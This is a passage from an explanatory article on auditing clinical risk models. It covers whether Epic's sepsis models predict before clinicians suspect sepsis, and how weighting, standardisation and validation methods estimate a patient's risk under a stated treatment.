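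Orders are an imperfect sign that clinicians suspect illness. Some hospitals measure lactate routinely, and cutting the record at a routine test discards later predictions that still came before staff suspected anything. A doctor may also worry for an hour before ordering a test, and the audit then wrongly counts predictions made during that hour as preceding the doctor's suspicion. It therefore helps to repeat the analysis with different orders.

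The auditor must also decide whether to count patients or individual scores, because these models produce a new score every 15 or 20 minutes. In a per-patient analysis, the auditor keeps only the highest score from each stay and checks whether the model ever flagged the patient in time. This suits decisions such as whether to put someone on a watch list. In a per-prediction analysis, the auditor checks for every score whether sepsis began within a set period, such as the next eight hours. This is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to every alert.

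When an auditor uses each patient's highest score, patients with more scores tend to rank higher. If scores were independent random numbers, a patient with m scores would have a higher maximum than a patient with n scores with probability m/(m + n). If patients with sepsis had eight hours of scores and the others had four, a model that produced pure noise would therefore have an AUROC of 0.67. A real patient's successive scores resemble each other, so the distortion is smaller in practice, but it can raise or lower the AUROC depending on which group the auditor observes for longer.

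### The first Epic sepsis model

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, applied this kind of audit to the first version of Epic's model. They used the scores it had produced during 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of the stays (4.9%), under a definition that combined two official US definitions. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition. The first such order was most often for a lactate test.

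The team took each patient's highest score before various cut-off points:

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 |
| Before the order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Before the first order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| Before the order for blood cultures | 0.53 |
| Before the first order for lactate or blood cultures | 0.49 |
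| Before any of these orders | 0.47 |

Before clinicians showed any sign of recognizing sepsis, the model predicted it no better than chance. At the hospital's alert threshold, 5% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, and the model flagged only one in five of the patients who developed it.

An AUROC below 0.5 normally means the model tended to rank patients in the wrong order. Here, the length of observation may explain the low value. Patients with sepsis met the definition a median of 5 hours after admission, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours. If the others' scores counted until discharge, those patients had many more chances to reach a high maximum.

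Dropping later scores also leaves the model with less data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of recognition, compared with 79 when they met the definition. To separate this effect from reliance on the orders, Kamran and colleagues trained a simple comparison model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and earlier visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 at the same cut-off, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger fall suggests that Epic's model relied on clinicians' actions. But the comparison model's AUROC fell about 60% as much without using any orders, so the orders probably do not account for all of the fall in Epic's model. Leaving out the orders is also not enough to produce an early warning, since the comparison model reached only 0.51.

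News reports gave a final figure of 53% instead of 0.47. The 53% comes from a University of Michigan press release, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), which describes the result before blood cultures. That cut-off can include scores from after a clinician ordered lactate or antibiotics, so 0.47 is the figure for predictions made before any recorded sign of suspicion. An AUROC of 0.53 also does not mean that 53% of the model's predictions were correct, though some reports called these figures accuracy.

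Epic did not dispute the numbers in its reply. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a spokesperson said other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. An alert that comes after the first test order could still have such effects, for example by prompting a hesitant doctor to start treatment.

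However, the evidence for the lower death rate is weak. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study with the same 44% figure, which compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff paying more attention to sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved no one. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not speed up antibiotic treatment.

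### What changed in version 2

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first was a logistic regression model with fixed weights, while the second combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. The definition of sepsis changed as well. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers of the first version identified sepsis from billing codes and set its start at the time a clinician intervened. Version 2 uses the Sepsis-3 definition, which Epic called the best one for its new model, as quoted in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* from Becker's Hospital Review.

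Clinicians' actions still influence both the features and the outcome in version 2. Dutta and colleagues list drugs given and procedures among the features but do not specify the drugs. The outcome, Sepsis-3, still depends on cultures and antibiotics. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original version, while 95, with 731 hospitals, used version 2.

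Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. They counted the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as recognition. The percentages in the table apply at a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
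| AUROC before Sepsis-3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead before recognition, hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

These results are much better than the first version's in 2024, and the AUROC hardly falls at the recognition cut-off. But the patients differ too, because Wong and colleagues included people who went home from the emergency department, many of whom are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. On the same visits, the first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 before Sepsis-3, compared with 0.62 in the 2024 study. Version 2 was better at every site, but by less than a comparison between the two studies would suggest.

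The alerts were also live during the study. If an alert led a doctor to order cultures an hour later, the analysis would count the alert as an hour ahead of the doctor. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have influenced the outcome and inflated accuracy. They add that the rate of sepsis did not change when version 2 arrived, and that all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version. This makes a large increase in diagnoses unlikely, but it does not show how many orders the alerts prompted.

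The results leave out some of the most urgent cases. The model is unreliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who met the sepsis definition in that hour and had no blood count available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

### Different definitions and different units of analysis

Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of version 2 silently at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US, so no alert could affect care. They compared three definitions of sepsis across 198,494 visits.

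| Definition | Main use | Share of visits | AUROC | Median lead, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 3.4 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 4.5 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 1.4 |

For Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.92 among patients who went home from the emergency department, about two-thirds of all visits, but only 0.75 among those admitted from it. The overall AUROC of 0.89 therefore depends heavily on the difference between people well enough to go home and people ill enough to stay. A hospital that wants alerts for admitted patients should expect an AUROC closer to 0.75.

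Dutta and colleagues concluded that performance was not significantly lower before clinicians recognised sepsis. For Sepsis-3, this offers limited reassurance because they dated onset from the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, and their main analysis already stopped there. Cutting the record at the first culture or antibiotic order could remove few further predictions, so the AUROC had little room to change. SEP-1 onset is dated from signs of inflammation and organ failure, and the AUROC for SEP-1 did fall slightly.

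Cutting the record at the first lactate order, however, lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, improved when averaged across thresholds, possibly because sepsis was more common among the remaining patients. This could happen if, for example, the analysis kept only those who had a lactate test. The drop in AUROC may therefore partly reflect a change in the patients, so it does not prove that the model relies on lactate orders, but it does not support the conclusion that nothing changed either.

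Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the same patients both ways. They used 31,951 hospital visits in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, where version 2 was running silently and without local training. The per-patient AUROC was 0.86, calculated from each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis and every other patient's highest score from their whole stay.

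Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so they had little time to reach a high score. False alarms earlier in the stay of a patient who later developed sepsis did not count. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the resulting AUROC does not match any decision a clinician makes because it uses different time windows for patients with and without sepsis.

For the per-prediction analysis, they looked at every hour from the second hour after admission. They took each patient's highest score in the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. When they silenced alerts for eight hours after each alarm, as many hospitals do, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, perhaps because early false alarms suppressed later, correct ones. (This 0.53 has nothing to do with the figure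 in the 2024 news reports.)

Two groups using locally trained models found higher per-prediction AUROCs. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour window, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with an eight-hour window. Tuttle and colleagues also compared patients who had been in hospital for the same length of time, which is a harder test than mixing new arrivals with patients on their fifth day. They did not cut off the record at the first order, so their study does not show whether the model was ahead of the staff.

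### The argument that judgment is a shortcut

Yang and colleagues propose that developers answer two questions before a hospital uses a model: whether the information behind its performance is available when staff most need help, and whether anyone has tested the model under the conditions that will apply there, such as at another hospital with different habits. They argue that the usual checks, including tests for leaked data and trials on outside patients, can leave both questions unanswered.

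Their formal argument begins with how an order comes to carry information. Suppose clinicians worry about a share b₁ of the patients who are ill and b₀ of those who are not. They order a test for a share q₁ of the patients they worry about and q₀ of the rest. Then

P(order | ill) − P(order | not ill) = (q₁ − q₀) · (b₁ − b₀)

If clinicians worry about 80% of ill patients and 10% of the others, and order the test for 90% of the patients they worry about and 20% of the rest, the ordering rates for ill patients and the others differ by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, or 49 percentage points. An order is then a strong clue to the illness. If clinicians cannot recognise the illness, or if everyone gets the test, both groups are tested at the same rate and the order carries no information about the illness.

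Adding an informative test order to a model's other features improves the best prediction it can make. But Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting score adds no information for someone who already knows those other features and the clinician's assessment. The proof assumes that the order reflects the illness only through that assessment and the other features. It would not apply if, for example, a nurse ordered the test because of a sign that the doctor had not noticed and the record did not include.

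They also show why a long lead time can mislead:

event time − alert time = (recognition time − alert time) + (event time − recognition time)

Suppose a doctor correctly suspects an illness and orders a test at hour 1, at hour 2 the model issues an alert based on that order, and the illness is confirmed at hour 10. The alert comes eight hours before the confirmation but an hour after the doctor suspected the illness. If doctors order the test for every patient who has the illness and for no one else, the model has a perfect AUROC of 1, even though it uses no future data and never alerts doctors to an illness they don't already suspect.

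For the question about other hospitals, Yang and colleagues imagine two groups of clinicians. Half of each group's patients are ill. Test orders correctly indicate whether a patient is ill 90% of the time in one group and 60% in the other. A model trained on an equal mix of both learns that an order means a 75% risk, but the true risk after an order is 90% in the first group and 60% in the second. In the second group, the model's average squared error is worse than if it gave every patient a risk of 50%. Both groups order the test equally often, so a hospital that monitored only the number of orders would not notice the problem.

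Some vendors may claim that a model not only forecasts well but also detects a change in the patient before the staff do. To test this, Yang and colleagues want an independent judgment of when the change became detectable. In their example, reviewers assess a patient three days after pancreatic surgery, using only what was in the record by 6 a.m. and without knowing what happened next. An alert supports the claim if it comes after the point when the reviewers judge the change became detectable and before the first sign that staff had recognised it. An earlier alert may still be a useful forecast, but it did not detect a change that was already visible.

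The paper contains no patient data, so it shows that the fault is possible but not how common it is. The review it proposes would take a lot of work, and the reviewers would still rely partly on tests that someone ordered out of concern. The records also can't always show why an order carries information. A routine rule that triggers a test whenever a patient's condition changes could produce the same data as a worried doctor's order. An auditor would have to ask staff or find the recorded reason for each order to tell the two apart.

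### When clinicians' judgment is a legitimate input

A model can reasonably use clinicians' suspicion if its users already share that suspicion. Once doctors are treating someone for possible sepsis, they may want to know how likely the patient is to need intensive care, and the tests and drugs ordered so far help estimate that. A score can also pass on one person's concern to, for example, a doctor starting a night shift with 40 unfamiliar patients. Developers should test such a model using scores produced after the first order, since this is when staff will use it.

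The same features are a poor basis for an early warning, especially on an understaffed ward. If nobody has had time to examine a patient, the record contains no orders, and the model may give the patient a lower risk score as a result. The score would then be least reliable where staff are most likely to miss the illness.

Developers can leave out the orders, but the data will still reflect staff suspicion, because worried staff also measure vital signs more often. A stricter option is to use only information that exists before anyone has fully assessed the patient. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review, describes an emergency department model by Prasad and colleagues that uses only data from triage, the first quick check on arrival. This limits the influence of a doctor's later suspicion but leaves the model with less information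 about each patient.

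## Estimating a patient's risk under a stated treatment

The audits described so far can show that a score depends on how staff treated or tested past patients. They do not supply the number a doctor needs when deciding whether to treat, which is the patient's potential risk:

P(Yₜ = 1 | X)

Here Yₜ is the outcome a patient would have under treatment t (1 for death, 0 for survival), and X is the patient's features. The records show each past patient's outcome only under the treatment they received. To estimate potential risk, a developer therefore has to use the outcomes of patients who received t to infer how the others would have fared under it.

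### When treated patients can stand in for untreated ones

Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, set out three conditions for this: consistency, no unmeasured confounding, and positivity.

Consistency means that patients recorded as getting treatment t had the outcome they would have had under t as the doctor's question defines it. It fails when one label covers several kinds of care. "Ordinary care" on a hospital ward includes oxygen, nurses and a quick transfer if the patient gets worse, so a doctor can't use the death rate there to estimate a patient's risk at home.

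No unmeasured confounding means that, among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment was unrelated to how they would have fared. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*, a review by Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026), points out that this assumption fails when doctors act on unrecorded information, such as an impression of frailty or a family's wishes.

Positivity means that some patients of every kind received each option. In an example from the same review, a protocol requires dialysis for everyone with a creatinine above 3.0, so the records cannot show how such patients do without it.

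An auditor can look for gaps in positivity by counting the treated and untreated patients in each patient group. The auditor cannot confirm by calculation that the records contain every reason for treatment, so people who know how doctors decided whom to treat have to judge that.

Accounting for those reasons may take more features than the finished model uses. A developer might need 60 recorded facts to explain who went to intensive care, yet want a model that uses only age, asthma and blood pressure. Boyer and colleagues use the full set to remove confounding and the short list to make predictions. Developers still need to choose the full set carefully, because adjusting for something that two other factors both influence can create a false link between those two factors, as in the obesity paradox.

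### Standardisation and weighting

Let T be the treatment a patient actually got and Z the extra facts needed to account for it. Standardisation takes the death rate among patients who got t, separately for each value of Z, and averages these rates over all patients with features X:

P(Yₜ = 1 | X) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X, Z = z, T = t) · P(Z = z | X)

Inverse probability weighting keeps only the patients who got t and lets each count for several people. The less likely a patient was to get t, the more people that patient represents:

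P(Yₜ = 1 | X) = E[ I(T = t) · Y / P(T = t | X, Z) | X ]

E is an average over patients, and I(T = t) is 1 for a patient who received treatment t and 0 for everyone else.

In the invented hospital from earlier, doctors randomly assigned 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, sending 950 to intensive care and 50 to ordinary care. Of the 50 in ordinary care, 15 died. Each of the 50 had a 5% chance of being assigned there, so each gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. The weighted total is 300 deaths among 1,000 patients, which gives the true risk under ordinary care, 30%. A model trained without treatment data would predict 7.2%.

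The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 17% to 43%, because even after weighting the estimate rests on 50 people. If all 1,000 had stayed in ordinary care, the interval would be about 27% to 33%.

Because all 50 patients have the same weight, dividing 15 by 50 gives the same answer. Weighting matters when doctors are more likely to choose the treatment for some patients than for others. Suppose instead that half of the 1,000 patients have mild pneumonia and half have severe, that the records show which, and that doctors mostly keep the mild cases on the ward.

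| Patients with asthma | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 500 | 500 |
| Stayed in ordinary care | 40 | 10 |
| Died in ordinary care | 4 | 5 |
| Weight | 12.5 | 50 |
| Weighted deaths | 50 | 250 |

The raw death rate in ordinary care is 9 out of 50, or 18%. Weighting gives 300 deaths per 1,000 patients, or 30%. Standardisation, which here averages the death rates for mild cases (10%) and severe cases (50%), also gives 30%. The corrected estimate is fragile because each death among the ten severe cases counts as 50 deaths, so one more or fewer would change the estimate by five percentage points.

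Real records have too many features for developers to count patients in every combination, so they fit models instead. Standardisation needs a model of the outcome, and weighting needs a model of who gets treated. According to Boyer and colleagues, weighting is easier to do with ordinary software because it does not need a further step to average over Z. Doubly robust methods use both models and, with enough data, give the right answer if either model is correct.

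These methods don't help if the records lack the severity of the pneumonia. Suppose doctors left 50 of the mild cases in ordinary care and sent everyone else to intensive care. With a 10% risk, five of the 50 die. The program gives each of the 50 a weight of 20, as before, and reports a risk of 10% with an interval of about 2% to 18%. The true risk for the whole group is still 30%. Nothing in the output reveals the error, since the weights look reasonable and the interval is narrower than in the random case. The estimate is also below the 12% for patients without asthma, so the causal method has reproduced the asthma rule.

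### Treatment that starts after the prediction

Patients often start a treatment days or years after the prediction, as the statin users in the QRISK3 data did. Suppose a second hospital puts 1,000 pneumonia patients on an ordinary ward. By the next day, 400 have low blood oxygen, and 40% of them would die without intensive care. The other 600 have normal oxygen and a 5% risk of dying there. If everyone stayed on the ward, 190 patients, or 19%, would die.

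But doctors move 300 of the patients with low oxygen and 60 of the others to intensive care. Of the 640 who remain, 67 die, or 10.5%. A developer who drops the patients who moved would underestimate the ward's risk by almost half. Weighting corrects this. Each remaining patient with low oxygen had a 25% chance of staying, so they count as four people, while each with normal oxygen had a 90% chance and counts as 1.11. The weighted number of deaths is 190 again. The finished model can still make its prediction at admission, because the developer uses the second day's oxygen reading only to calculate the weights.

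Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, describe the general procedure. The analyst stops following each patient at the moment the patient departs from the treatment plan in question, which they call artificial censoring, and weights the patients who remain by

1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)

where each p is the chance, given the patient's record up to then, of keeping to the plan during one period. These weights can become very large. A patient with a 90% chance of staying untreated each month has a weight of 3.5 after a year. At 70% a month, the weight is 72, and a few such patients can dominate the result.

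Comparing several treatment plans is harder because treatment and health influence each other. A patient's oxygen level on the second day depends on the first day's treatment and affects what doctors do next. If a developer adds the second day's oxygen level to an ordinary regression model, the estimated effect of the first day's treatment leaves out any benefit that came from raising that level. If the developer leaves the oxygen level out, later treatment can look harmful because the sickest patients get it.

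Marginal structural models deal with this by using weights instead of an extra feature. The developer weights each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatments they received, calculated period by period. In the weighted data, oxygen no longer predicts who gets treated next. A regression on the admission features and the treatment plan can then estimate the risk under each plan, if the three conditions hold in every period.

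### Taking the treatment effect from trials

Developers can also take a treatment's effect from randomised trials and fix it in the model. This avoids estimating the effect from confounded records, but assumes that the effect is the same in the recorded patients as in the trial patients. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* compares several ways of doing this when predicting the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease.

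| Model | Jane's risk without blood pressure drugs | Jane's risk with them | Average calibration error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-causal | 15.3% | 17.7% | 0.1 |
| Treatment offset | 17.3% | 12.8% | 0.1 |
| Unexposed mediator | 17.5% | 13.0% | 0.1 |
| Modifiable risk factor | 18.7% | 12.0% | 0.5 |
| Two-component | 16.9% | 10.7% | 0.1 |

The non-causal model learns the effect of the drugs from the records and gets the direction wrong, as PREDICT did. The treatment offset model replaces that learned effect with the effect estimated in trials. Its predictions make sense at the first visit but not afterwards. If Jane takes the drugs and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120, her predicted risk on treatment falls from 12.8% to 11.1%, because the model counts the benefit twice, once for the drugs and once for the lower blood pressure they produced.

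The unexposed mediator model avoids double counting by using Jane's last blood pressure reading before she started treatment, so her predictions stay at 17.5% and 13.0%. This method becomes impractical when many treatments affect many measurements.

The modifiable risk factor model represents every intervention by its effect on blood pressure, cholesterol and weight. Each extra 1 mmHg of blood pressure, for example, raises the rate of cardiovascular disease by 2.5%. In the table, the drugs lower Jane's pressure to 120. The model can also estimate risk under a diet or exercise programme that the training records never mention, but it assumes that a given fall in blood pressure brings the same benefit whatever caused it. It was also less well calibrated, with errors above 1.4 percentage points for a tenth of the patients.

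The two-component model restores the accuracy. It uses an ordinary predictive model to estimate risk at the first visit and a causal component to handle every later change. It estimates Jane's risk at 12.6% with statins, 15.2% if she loses five points of body mass index, and 6.2% if all three risk factors reach healthy levels. However, the software must store her first-visit values indefinitely. It also treats any later change in her blood pressure as the result of an intervention, although blood pressure can change by itself.

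The calibration figures for the causal models are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers adjusted patients' outcomes using the same treatment effects they had built into the models. An error in those effects would therefore not show up. When they varied the assumed effects, calibration hardly changed across the whole cohort, probably because fewer than one in ten patients was taking the drugs at the start. Among patients who were taking them, the models appeared to overestimate risk more when the researchers assumed a stronger true effect.

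The researchers also tried artificial censoring and weighting, which does not depend on the imported effects. The two-component model was miscalibrated by this test. But a few patients had extremely large weights, and the same method produced treatment effects in the wrong direction, which suggests confounding that the researchers could not remove using the recorded data. The test therefore neither confirms nor refutes the model's predictions under treatment.

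### Prostate cancer without surgery

Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario*, estimated treatment effects from the records themselves. They studied men in Turin whose prostate cancer had not spread at diagnosis. Of 710 with complete data, 302 had their prostate removed within six months. Over five years, 48 of the 710 developed metastases and 83 died of something else first. Those deaths are a competing risk because a man who has died can no longer develop metastases.

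The team used the g-formula, which extends standardisation to a sequence of time steps. They fitted models for the monthly chance of metastasis and of death from other causes, given a man's features and whether he had had surgery. They then simulated 7,090 men month by month, with none of them having surgery. In the simulation, 7.4% developed metastases and 14.9% died from other causes, compared with 6.8% and 11.7% in the real cohort.

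In this simulated population, a model that ignored surgery did almost as well as one refitted to that population, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.84. Refitting moved 11.6% of the men into a different five-point risk band, 7.1% upwards and 4.5% downwards. The change was small partly because more of the simulated men died of other causes before their cancer could spread, which an analyst who looked only at metastases would miss.

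The confidence intervals for these results are narrow, but they come from resampling the simulated men and assume that the fitted g-formula is correct. They leave out the much larger uncertainty from having only 48 real cases of metastasis. "Treatment-naive" is also too strong, since the men without surgery could have had radiotherapy or hormone treatment. The estimates therefore describe risk without surgery under the other treatments used in Turin about 15 years ago.

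### Showing the expected treatment beside the risk

A more modest proposal keeps the ordinary risk score but shows users which treatments it assumes. Loreaux, Yu and colleagues (2022) cite the asthma rule as their motivation in *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions*. They trained one neural network on data from the first 24 hours of 18,335 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III to predict both death and 13 treatments, including transfusions, antibiotics and ventilation.

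The AUROC was 0.82 for death and, for treatments, ranged from 0.63 for ventilation to 0.96 for paralysing drugs. One group of patients had a low predicted risk of death but a high predicted need for treatment, and clinicians identified them as people recovering from heart surgery. Two men in their eighties had similarly low risk scores after bypass operations, but the model predicted that one would need mainly diuretics and the other would need blood, fluids and drugs to support his blood pressure.

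For an asthma patient in the first invented hospital, such a display would show a 7% risk of death beside a 95% chance of intensive care. A doctor could see that the low risk may depend on intensive care, but the display would not show that the risk of death without it is 30%. The developers would also need treatment records to train the model. Loreaux and colleagues had not yet tested the idea with clinicians.

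### Validating a prediction when each patient has one outcome

Developers usually check a model by comparing its predictions with what happened. If the model predicts risk without treatment and half the test patients were treated, this comparison is misleading even when the model is perfect. Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues measured this problem in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (2017), using simulations where they knew the right answer. They developed a model on untreated patients and tested it on 1,000 other simulated patients, half of whom got a treatment that halved their odds of the outcome. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of 15 scenarios.

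The table gives the number of observed outcomes divided by the number the model predicted. The correct value is 1.00 in every row.

| Who got treated | Ignoring treatment | Excluding treated patients | Weighting, then excluding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patients | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mostly those at higher risk | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Nearly everyone above 18% risk | 0.72 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
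| Mostly those at higher risk, with a strong hidden risk factor | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Ignoring treatment made a good model appear to overestimate risk. Excluding treated patients fixes this when treatment is random, but it shrinks the sample. The average also looks right in the second and third rows, but exclusion there removes high-risk patients more often than others, so the result provides little information about them. Under the 18% rule, exclusion lowered the AUROC from its true value of 0.67 to 0.60. Weighting did no better there, because almost no untreated patients remained above the threshold. The estimates that averaged 0.98 had a standard deviation of 0.44, so a single study could easily have found 0.5 or 1.4.

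The last row is the most worrying for an auditor because, with a strong hidden risk factor, weighting gave a much worse estimate than ignoring treatment. A hospital that trusted the weighted estimate would conclude that a sound model overestimated risk more than twofold.

Comparing predictions with observed outcomes can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. In a simulation by Boyer and colleagues, one model ignored treatment and another used weights to predict outcomes without treatment. Their true average squared errors for untreated outcomes were 3.6 and 1.0, respectively. Their errors against the observed outcomes were 2.9 and 5.5, which made the worse model look better. Weighting the test patients recovered the true errors.

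The same team then estimated the risk of cardiovascular disease without statins, using data from 4,149 eligible people in a study of American adults. The weighted model was better calibrated for this risk than the ordinary one, which generally underestimated it. But three ways of calculating the weighted model's squared error gave 0.085, 0.087 and 0.099. These should agree if the models used in the calculations are correct, so at least one of those models was probably wrong. Comparing several methods can help reveal this kind of mistake, though the same hidden confounding can affect all of them.

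Keogh and van Geloven extended these checks to survival times and to treatments that start during follow-up. Their method stops following test patients when they depart from the treatment plan, weights the rest, and then calculates calibration, a version of the AUROC, and the Brier score. In simulations that met the method's assumptions, it recovered the true performance. When they broke the assumptions, the method was biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons it was less biased than selecting only the patients who had followed the plan.

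They applied it to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver transplant. The outcome was death or removal from the list because of worsening health. The models predicted an average three-year risk of 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. After weighting, the observed number of outcomes was 0.98 times the predicted number without a transplant and 1.06 times with one. The chance of ranking two patients correctly was 0.75 without a transplant but only 0.56 with one. The models can therefore help identify who is in most danger while waiting, but they are little help in predicting who will do best with a new liver.

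Such checks are still uncommon. Keogh and van Geloven cite a review of 13 studies on prediction under interventions, none of which had assessed how well its predictions performed. The test data must also record when and why each treatment started and stopped. Many datasets that are good enough to validate an ordinary risk model lack this information.

### Looking for hidden confounding

A negative control is a comparison in which the treatment should make no difference. If the analysis finds a difference, something other than the treatment must be responsible. The prostate cancer study contains an example, although Zugna and colleagues do not call it that. Men who had surgery died of other causes at 0.39 times the rate of men who did not (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.75). Removing a prostate is unlikely to give that much protection against heart attacks and strokes. The researchers suspected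 that surgeons had chosen healthier men, and that the data on age, other illnesses and social deprivation did not fully capture this. Some of the extra deaths in their simulation without surgery were therefore probably not caused by the lack of surgery.

A negative control can also be a group of patients. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* uses the example of proton therapy, a newer alternative to standard radiotherapy with photons. A model trained on patients treated before proton therapy was available predicts how later patients would have done with photons. For the later patients who did get photons, observed and predicted outcomes should match on average. If they don't, the gap between observed and predicted outcomes in the proton group is not a reliable measure of proton therapy's effect. Passing either kind of test is only mildly reassuring, because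 the confounding that affects the treatment of interest may not affect the control.

Trial results offer a more direct comparison. If a method applied to the records cannot reproduce a treatment effect established in trials, its estimates of potential risks are not credible either. Lin's group used this comparison to recognise that weighting had failed for blood pressure drugs in the New Zealand data. But trials mostly report average effects in selected patients, so a model could match the average and still be wrong about a small group such as people with asthma.

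Comparing hospitals that treat similar patients differently helps check risk estimates. If one hypothetical hospital sends 95% of its asthma patients to intensive care and another sends half, their recorded death rates will be 7.2% and 18%, but estimates of the risk under ordinary care should be close to 30% at both. If one hospital's estimate is 10% and the other's is 25%, either confounding remains or ordinary care differs between them. Agreement is less informative, because doctors at both hospitals may keep the mildest cases on the ward. Trials that assign treatment at random avoid that problem. *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* describes training causal models on one large randomized stroke trial and testing them on another, then swapping the two. If a model fails on the second trial, confounding by indication cannot be the cause, and chance or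 real differences between the patients are more likely explanations.

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong hidden confounding would have to be to change a decision. Return to the hospital that estimated a 10% risk for asthma patients from 50 mild cases. Suppose the other 950 would have had k times the risk of those 50 under ordinary care. The risk for the whole group is then

10% × (0.05 + 0.95 × k)

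If k is 1, the estimate of 10% is right. If k is 1.2, the risk is 11.9%, about the same as for patients without asthma. If k is 2, it is 19.5%, and if k is 3, it is 29%. The claim that asthma patients are safer on the ward therefore fails if those sent to intensive care would have been only about a fifth more likely to die on the ward than those treated there. Most doctors would expect a bigger difference, so the hospital should not rely on the estimate. The calculation cannot determine k, but doctors can estimate it from charts or experience.

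### Causal models trained in advance

Fitting these models takes time and expertise, so researchers have started to train general-purpose ones that work on new datasets without refitting. *A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation* (Chen, Gan et al., 2026) introduced PICLE-PFN, a model trained on simulated patients. Researchers can change a simulated patient's treatment and see what happens, so the training data included outcomes that real records never show. An analyst gives the model records of past patients and their treatments, the treatments those patients would have received under a proposed plan, and a new patient's history. The model then predicts the new patient's average outcome under the plan.

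The team tested the method on one simulated cancer dataset and six partly simulated datasets based on MIMIC. It had the lowest error on six of the seven, beating the best competing method by up to 12.2%, and came third on the other. It was also about 100 to 5,000 times faster than the two strongest alternatives. Its 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time in the two settings where the team checked.

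These tests needed simulated outcomes because nobody knows all the potential outcomes of real patients. The one test on real records compared predictions of blood pressure under the treatments patients actually got. PICLE-PFN was slightly more accurate than its competitor, with an error of 0.730 against 0.736 two steps ahead, but this result does not show that it can predict how patients would have fared under another treatment.

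The researchers also added a hidden confounder to one of the simulated settings, and the model's error stayed fairly stable as the confounder grew stronger. They caution that this stability is not guaranteed, since the model still assumes the records contain every important reason for treatment. It also handles only yes-or-no treatments and cannot yet account for patients who leave a study early, which limits its use for predicting survival.

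Pretrained models not built for causal questions face the same limits. In *Machine learning models for estimating counterfactuals*, Liu, Dankar and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of model, including the pretrained TabPFN, on data from 437 children with Crohn's disease who took infliximab. The models then predicted how 147 children who took a similar drug, adalimumab, would have done on infliximab. The results agreed with an earlier analysis that had matched similar children in the two groups and found no significant difference between the drugs. But both analyses used the same cohort and could adjust only for what its records contained, so an unrecorded difference between the groups could have biased both in the same way.

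Pretraining cannot replace treatment data. The MedisGroups pneumonia records have no treatment column, so an analyst could not prepare the input that PICLE-PFN requires. Nor could an analyst tell from features and outcomes alone whether treatment or biology explains the asthma rule. Pretraining could at most make one explanation seem more likely, based on which was more common among the simulated patients.

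## Why an accurate model can still harm patients

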